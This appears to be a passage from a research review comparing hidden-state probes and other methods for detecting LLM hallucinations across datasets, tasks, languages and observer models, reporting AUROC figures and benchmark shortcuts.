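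### From RAGTruth to SQuAD

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, trained four detectors on Llama-2-7B's answers in RAGTruth: logistic regression on hidden states, random forests on hidden states, SAPLMA, and a classifier on sparse autoencoder features. They also tuned ReDeEP on the same data, then tested all five detectors on SQuAD, where the model answered questions about short Wikipedia passages and Llama-3-70B judged the answers.

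Logistic regression's AUROC fell from 0.795 on RAGTruth to 0.514 on SQuAD. ReDeEP's fell from 0.732 to 0.516 and SAPLMA's from 0.749 to 0.552. The other two methods scored about 0.50 and 0.48 on SQuAD.

Much of the earlier success came from the way RAGTruth mixes question answering, summaries and descriptions of structured data. In the test set, 82% of Llama-2-7B's data descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 34% of its other answers. A rule that flags only data descriptions, and flags all of them, catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 correct ones. Its AUROC is 0.712, slightly above the 0.704 that SAPLMA had in ReDeEP's published comparison. Knowing the task, without seeing the answer, provides about 0.15 bits of information about the error label. The task is easy to detect from hidden states because the prompts for data descriptions use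 the distinctive JSON format. A linear probe recognised those prompts perfectly.

The rule is useless within a single task, where the detectors also did much worse. Logistic regression scored 0.638 to 0.690 on the three tasks separately. ReDeEP scored 0.636 on question answering, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on data descriptions.

This also helps explain the collapse on SQuAD. All of its questions belong to one task, so a detector that had mainly learned to tell tasks apart would score about 0.5. But SQuAD also differs from RAGTruth in its answers and in who labelled them. Dubanowska and colleagues kept the layers that had worked best on the pooled RAGTruth data, which may favour layers where the task is easy to identify. These detectors failed to transfer, but hidden states may still contain evidence of hallucination that would transfer. RAGLens, for instance, kept more of its accuracy when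 it moved from RAGTruth to other collections of summaries.

Tuning alone can make a method's accuracy depend on the tuning dataset. For Llama-3-8B on Dolly, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.62 with settings chosen on Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen on RAGTruth.

### What the question gives away

A detector can also learn which questions a model tends to get wrong. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measure how far this alone can go. They call the measure the approximate question-side effect, or AQE, and compute it in four steps:

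1. Have the language model answer a set of questions, and label each answer right or wrong.
2. Give only the questions to a separate text encoder, which turns each one into a vector.
3. Train a classifier on these vectors to predict whether the language model answered correctly.
4. Measure the classifier's AUROC on new questions. This is the AQE.

The encoder has only 22.7 million parameters, so it stores few facts, and it has no access to the language model's hidden states. The classifier therefore has to rely on the type of question. For Llama-3-8B, the AQE was 0.826 on ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, and 0.667 to 0.701 on five other datasets.

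Several clues make this possible. A model may be better at science than at history, and yes-or-no questions are easy to guess. Answer keys can also be incomplete. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, "mathematics" counts as an error, and the classifier learns to predict errors on similar questions.

To estimate what the hidden states contribute, Seo and colleagues subtract:

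model-side contribution ≈ AUROC of the probe − AQE

On ParaRel, the probe read the hidden state before the answer and scored 0.888, a contribution of 0.062 after subtracting the AQE score. The researchers then split the questions so that training and test sets covered different domains. The probe fell to 0.703 and the AQE to 0.576, for a contribution of 0.128. They conclude that the probe makes more use of model-side information when the shortcuts are weaker. A simpler explanation is that a lower baseline leaves more room for improvement, as it did with the security identifiers. The probe closed 35% of the gap between the AQE and a perfect score on the original split, and 30% on the new one. Subtracting the AQE score is a form of baselined probing, so it can understate what the hidden states add to the question.

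When the domains changed, token confidence outperformed the probe on ParaRel but not on Explain, a dataset that requires long answers. Seo and colleagues asked the model to answer in one word, then averaged the highest probabilities at the first answer token. On ParaRel, this score had an AUROC of 0.692 in the original version and 0.731 across domains. Combining it with the probe gave 0.761. On Explain, the score had an AUROC of 0.623 across domains, against 0.686 for the probe.

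Question-side clues can still be useful. If a model is worse at history, a detector should rate its history answers as more likely to be wrong. But the clue can't be used to tell which of those answers are wrong, and it may be misleading on topics outside the training data.

### Right and wrong answers from different sources

In some benchmarks that supply ready-made answers, the correct and false answers come from different sources, so a detector may learn to recognise the source. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) looks for this problem in a comparison of 22 detection methods across 12 models and six datasets, four of which supply the answers.

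The control compares the words of the hallucinated answer with those of the reference answer, without using a language model. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, a widely used set of questions with false answers written by ChatGPT. It was 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

The researchers also tested DRIFT, a probe they developed that uses the changes between hidden states at four upper layers. With Llama-3.3-70B, DRIFT scored 0.96 on the answers supplied by HaluEval, but 0.62 on the model's own answers to the questions.

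The drop to 0.62 is better evidence of the problem than the control's 0.98, because the control uses the reference answer, which a detector in everyday use wouldn't have. If the correct items in a benchmark are the reference answers, word matching will identify them even if the false ones have no recognisable style.

*MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) uses another such dataset, which pairs the official answer to each TriviaQA question with a wrong answer written by Gemma-2-2B. Its detector, which reads hidden states across many layers, had an AUROC of 0.983 with Mistral-7B. The detector could have achieved much of this by distinguishing a language model's phrasing from an answer key's. Taking both right and wrong answers from the same model would remove that clue.

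Hussain and Kantarcioglu put more weight on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields in which, by their account, models wrote the answers freely. DRIFT scored 0.915 on it and SAPLMA 0.911, and each averaged 0.879 over the 12 models. But the paper reports two different AUROCs for its control on this dataset, 0.77 in one place and about 0.50 in another. If 0.77 is right, wording could explain much of the probes' success.

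The probes also transferred poorly. In a separate test, DRIFT trained on HaluBench scored 0.804 on that dataset, 0.595 on TruthfulQA and 0.522 on RAGTruth. When trained on HaluEval, it scored higher on HaluBench (0.725) than on HaluEval itself (0.640), which is hard to explain if each dataset has its own version of the signal.

### Facts, summaries and mathematics

The kind of error affects detection accuracy, as does the dataset. *Hallucination Detection via Internal States and Structured Reasoning Consistency* (Song, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on factual questions from TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The detectors included HaloScope, which learns from the hidden states of unlabelled answers, and V-STaR, which judges the model's written reasoning.

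For Qwen2.5-7B, HaloScope had an AUROC of 0.793 on TruthfulQA and 0.815 on TriviaQA, but 0.704 on mathematics. V-STaR had 0.639 and 0.711 on the factual sets and 0.766 on mathematics. Llama-2-7B showed the same pattern.

Song and colleagues attribute this to what each detector can check. A model may carry out a wrong step as confidently as a right one, so its internal states give little sign of the error. Reading the written argument can reveal a step that doesn't follow, but a valid argument from a false premise will look sound. Combining both kinds of evidence gave 0.840 and 0.857 on the factual sets and 0.792 on mathematics.

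Not all probes do worse on reasoning. SAPLMA scored between 0.597 and 0.624 on all three datasets. Mrykhin and Malykh's linear probe did slightly better on school mathematics than on trivia, and Obeso and colleagues' entity probe also worked well on mathematical solutions. Unlike HaloScope, those two probes learned from labelled answers. Seo and colleagues did not measure the question-side effect for mathematics, so even a successful probe may be detecting that a problem is hard. None of these tests separates formal logic from calculation.

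Summaries are difficult because the evidence against a claim may be anywhere in a long source, and the summary may misstate that evidence in new words. In *Grounding Probes*, where a second model reads the finished answer, AUROCs on RAGTruth ranged from 0.770 to 0.838 for summaries, 0.858 to 0.870 for question answering and 0.861 to 0.880 for data descriptions. Summaries also had the lowest score in Dubanowska and colleagues' tests of logistic regression. Length may explain part of the advantage on question answering, since length alone had an AUROC of 0.712 there but only 0.515 on summaries.

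### Between English and Arabic

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested whether a detector trained in one language works in another. It used 772 TruthfulQA questions in English and in Arabic translation, and HalluScore, a separate set of Arabic questions. Six models answered, and GPT-4o labelled the answers. The detector was a small neural network that used token probabilities and the changes in hidden states and attention from layer to layer.

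In the table, the language before the arrow is the one used for training.

| Model | English → English | Arabic → Arabic | English → Arabic | Arabic → English | Arabic → HalluScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 0.699 | 0.647 | 0.507 | 0.573 | 0.545 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.700 | 0.789 | 0.433 | 0.439 | 0.657 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.673 | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.660 | 0.718 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.715 | 0.794 | 0.634 | 0.664 | 0.705 |
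| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.698 | 0.706 | 0.667 | 0.597 | 0.706 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.829 | 0.760 | 0.734 | 0.573 | 0.865 |

Detectors usually had a lower AUROC when they were trained in one language and tested in the other. On Arabic TruthfulQA, the average over the six models was 0.745 after training in Arabic and 0.626 after training in English. On the English version, it was 0.719 after training in English and 0.584 after training in Arabic. The AUROC for Phi-4-mini barely fell in either direction, while that for SILMA, which its developers optimised for Arabic, fell below chance in both. Aya's detector worked well when trained in English and tested in Arabic, but poorly the other way round.

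Changing the dataset within Arabic reduced performance less. Detectors trained on Arabic TruthfulQA averaged 0.699 on HalluScore, compared with 0.681 for detectors trained on HalluScore itself. Detectors trained on HalluScore averaged 0.676 on Arabic TruthfulQA, compared with 0.745 for detectors trained on that dataset. When both the language and the dataset changed, detectors trained on English TruthfulQA averaged 0.650 on HalluScore.

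The HalluScore figures are uncertain because the models answered few of its questions correctly. The reported F1 scores imply that only about a dozen of Aya's 206 test answers were correct, and AUROC compares every hallucinated answer with those correct ones.

Arabic token probabilities were lower and more spread out than English ones, so Alansari and colleagues rescaled each language's features separately to the same distribution. This gave the detectors some help that a user could reproduce only after collecting a batch of answers in the new language, though the answers wouldn't need labels. The hidden-state features were generally the most useful across settings, and the token probabilities were the least consistent.

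Alvi and colleagues translated HaluEval to cover languages with much less training text. With Mistral-7B, their detector's AUROC was 0.984 in English, 0.962 in French, 0.891 in Bangla and 0.785 in Amharic. They call this transfer but don't make clear whether they retrained the detector for each language. The translations keep HaluEval's ready-made false answers, so the scores may be too high in every language.

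### A second model as the reader

*Grounding Probes* and another study from October 2026 take the hidden states from a model that didn't write the answer. In *Grounding Probes*, this observer reads the source passages, the question and the finished answer in one pass, without generating any text. The probe averages the observer's hidden states over the answer's tokens at a middle layer, reduces the result to 512 numbers and applies logistic regression.

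The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 RAGTruth answers by six models. Its AUROC was 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen observer, slightly below the 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Differences between tasks explain little of this accuracy, since the probe with the larger observer still averaged 0.859 when scored on each task separately.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu had reached the opposite conclusion about RAGTruth, calling it unsolved for activation-based detection after DRIFT and SAPLMA scored 0.47 and 0.46 on it. A likely reason for the low scores is a shortage of data. They used 500 answers and kept a fifth for testing, so DRIFT had about 400 training examples for more than 49,000 inputs. *Grounding Probes* shows that a probe can easily fit noise even with far more data. Without the reduction to 512 numbers, and with default regularisation, the 14-billion-parameter observer's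 probe was almost perfect on its training answers but scored 0.801 on new ones.

The same probe worked on answers from different models, with an AUROC of 0.811 for GPT-4, 0.824 for GPT-3.5 and 0.842 to 0.916 for four open-weight models. Leaving one model's answers out of the training data changed the AUROC by no more than about 0.02. Detection was harder on HaluEval, where probes trained only on RAGTruth scored 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries.

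The probe also did better than asking the observers whether the answer contained anything unsupported, which gave AUROCs of 0.418 to 0.728. The researchers tried only one prompt, so a better one might narrow the gap.

*External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) compared probes on an observer's hidden states with probes on the writer's own, which *Grounding Probes* did not test. The task was to find the first token of each hallucination in answers written by Mistral-7B, and the observer was SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters. With the best classifier for each, the AUPRC was 0.242 for SmolLM2's hidden states and 0.221 for Mistral's, compared with 0.005 for guessing.

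That lead is very small. The test data contained only 57 such tokens, and Gupta and Buscaldi trained each classifier only once. Mistral's own hidden states did better with two of the five classifiers. The result shows that a smaller outside model can do nearly as well as the model that wrote the text, but not that outside models are generally better.

### Self-knowledge or a property of the text

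The observer results show that a probe can detect errors without relying on what the answering model "knows" about them, although researchers often describe probes as detecting such knowledge. An observer can compare an answer with the source passages, and its hidden states can represent a mismatch. For faithfulness errors, much of the signal therefore seems to come from the answer and its source, so any model that can read both has access to it.

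Answers from memory are a harder case because there is no source to compare them with. An observer model may have learned the right answer when the model that wrote the response hasn't. In Tan and colleagues' test on science questions, the hidden states of a 70-billion-parameter Llama were better at detecting Qwen2.5-7B's errors than Qwen's own hidden states. Detecting errors this way doesn't require self-knowledge either. An observer may also use the obscurity of the question as a clue.

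The writer could still have information that no observer can get from the text. Whether a model has learned a particular fact depends on its weights, and another model can only estimate this from the question and the answer. Conditional probing could test for such information by using the observer's hidden states as the baseline and adding the writer's. Tan and colleagues only averaged the scores of two separate probes, and Gupta and Buscaldi compared the two sources of hidden states without combining them, so whether the writer has such information remains open for most kinds of answer.

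### Results within and across datasets

The table collects results for the main tasks and signals. The model listed is the one whose hidden states or probabilities the detector used. Labels and test sets differ between studies, so comparisons are safest between rows from the same source.

| Dataset | Task | Signal | Model | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Within one dataset** | | | | | |
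| RAGTruth | All three tasks | Hidden states | Llama-2-7B | 0.795 | Dubanowska and colleagues |
| RAGTruth | Summaries | Hidden states | Llama-2-7B | 0.638 | Dubanowska and colleagues |
| RAGTruth | Summaries | Observer's hidden states | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.838 | *Grounding Probes* |
| ParaRel | Factual questions | Hidden states | Llama-3-8B | 0.888 | Seo and colleagues |
| ParaRel | Factual questions | Token confidence | Llama-3-8B | 0.692 | Seo and colleagues |
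| TruthfulQA | Factual questions | Hidden states (HaloScope) | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.793 | Song and colleagues |
| GSM8K | Mathematics | Hidden states (HaloScope) | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.704 | Song and colleagues |
| HaluBench | Questions in several fields | Hidden states (DRIFT) | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.915 | Hussain and Kantarcioglu |
| TruthfulQA, English | Factual questions | Hidden states, attention and probabilities | Aya-23-8B | 0.829 | Alansari and colleagues |
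| **Transfer** | | | | | |
| RAGTruth → SQuAD | Questions about a passage | Hidden states | Llama-2-7B | 0.514 | Dubanowska and colleagues |
| ParaRel → new domains | Factual questions | Hidden states | Llama-3-8B | 0.703 | Seo and colleagues |
| ParaRel → new domains | Factual questions | Token confidence | Llama-3-8B | 0.731 | Seo and colleagues |
| TruthfulQA, English → Arabic | Factual questions | Hidden states, attention and probabilities | Aya-23-8B | 0.734 | Alansari and colleagues |
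| RAGTruth → HaluEval | Question answering | Observer's hidden states | Four observers, 3B to 14B | 0.837 to 0.943 | *Grounding Probes* |
| RAGTruth → HaluEval | Summaries | Observer's hidden states | Four observers, 3B to 14B | 0.643 to 0.704 | *Grounding Probes* |

### Larger models

These studies read the internal states of models with 1.1 to 72 billion parameters. Within that range, size has no consistent effect. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests on TruthfulQA, DRIFT scored 0.590 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 0.808 for Qwen2.5-72B. On HaluBench, it scored nearly the same for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 (0.913) and Llama-3.3-70B (0.915).

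Using a larger model did not remove the question-side shortcuts either. When Seo and colleagues repeated their ParaRel test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the probe's result fell from 0.899 to 0.687 on new domains, while the confidence score's result went from 0.735 to 0.745.

The accuracy of probes on the largest current systems is unknown because none of these studies had access to a closed model's hidden states. An observer needs only the text, so it can be tested on closed models, but those in *Grounding Probes* were 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Only about one in ten of their answers contained a hallucination, and the probe's F1 score on these answers was about 0.40 at the default cutoff.

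Newer systems may make errors that a small observer can't detect, particularly on subjects where the observer has far less knowledge than the system. They can also work from much longer documents. The observers in *Grounding Probes* could process at most 4,096 tokens, and the longest test input was only about two thirds of that length.
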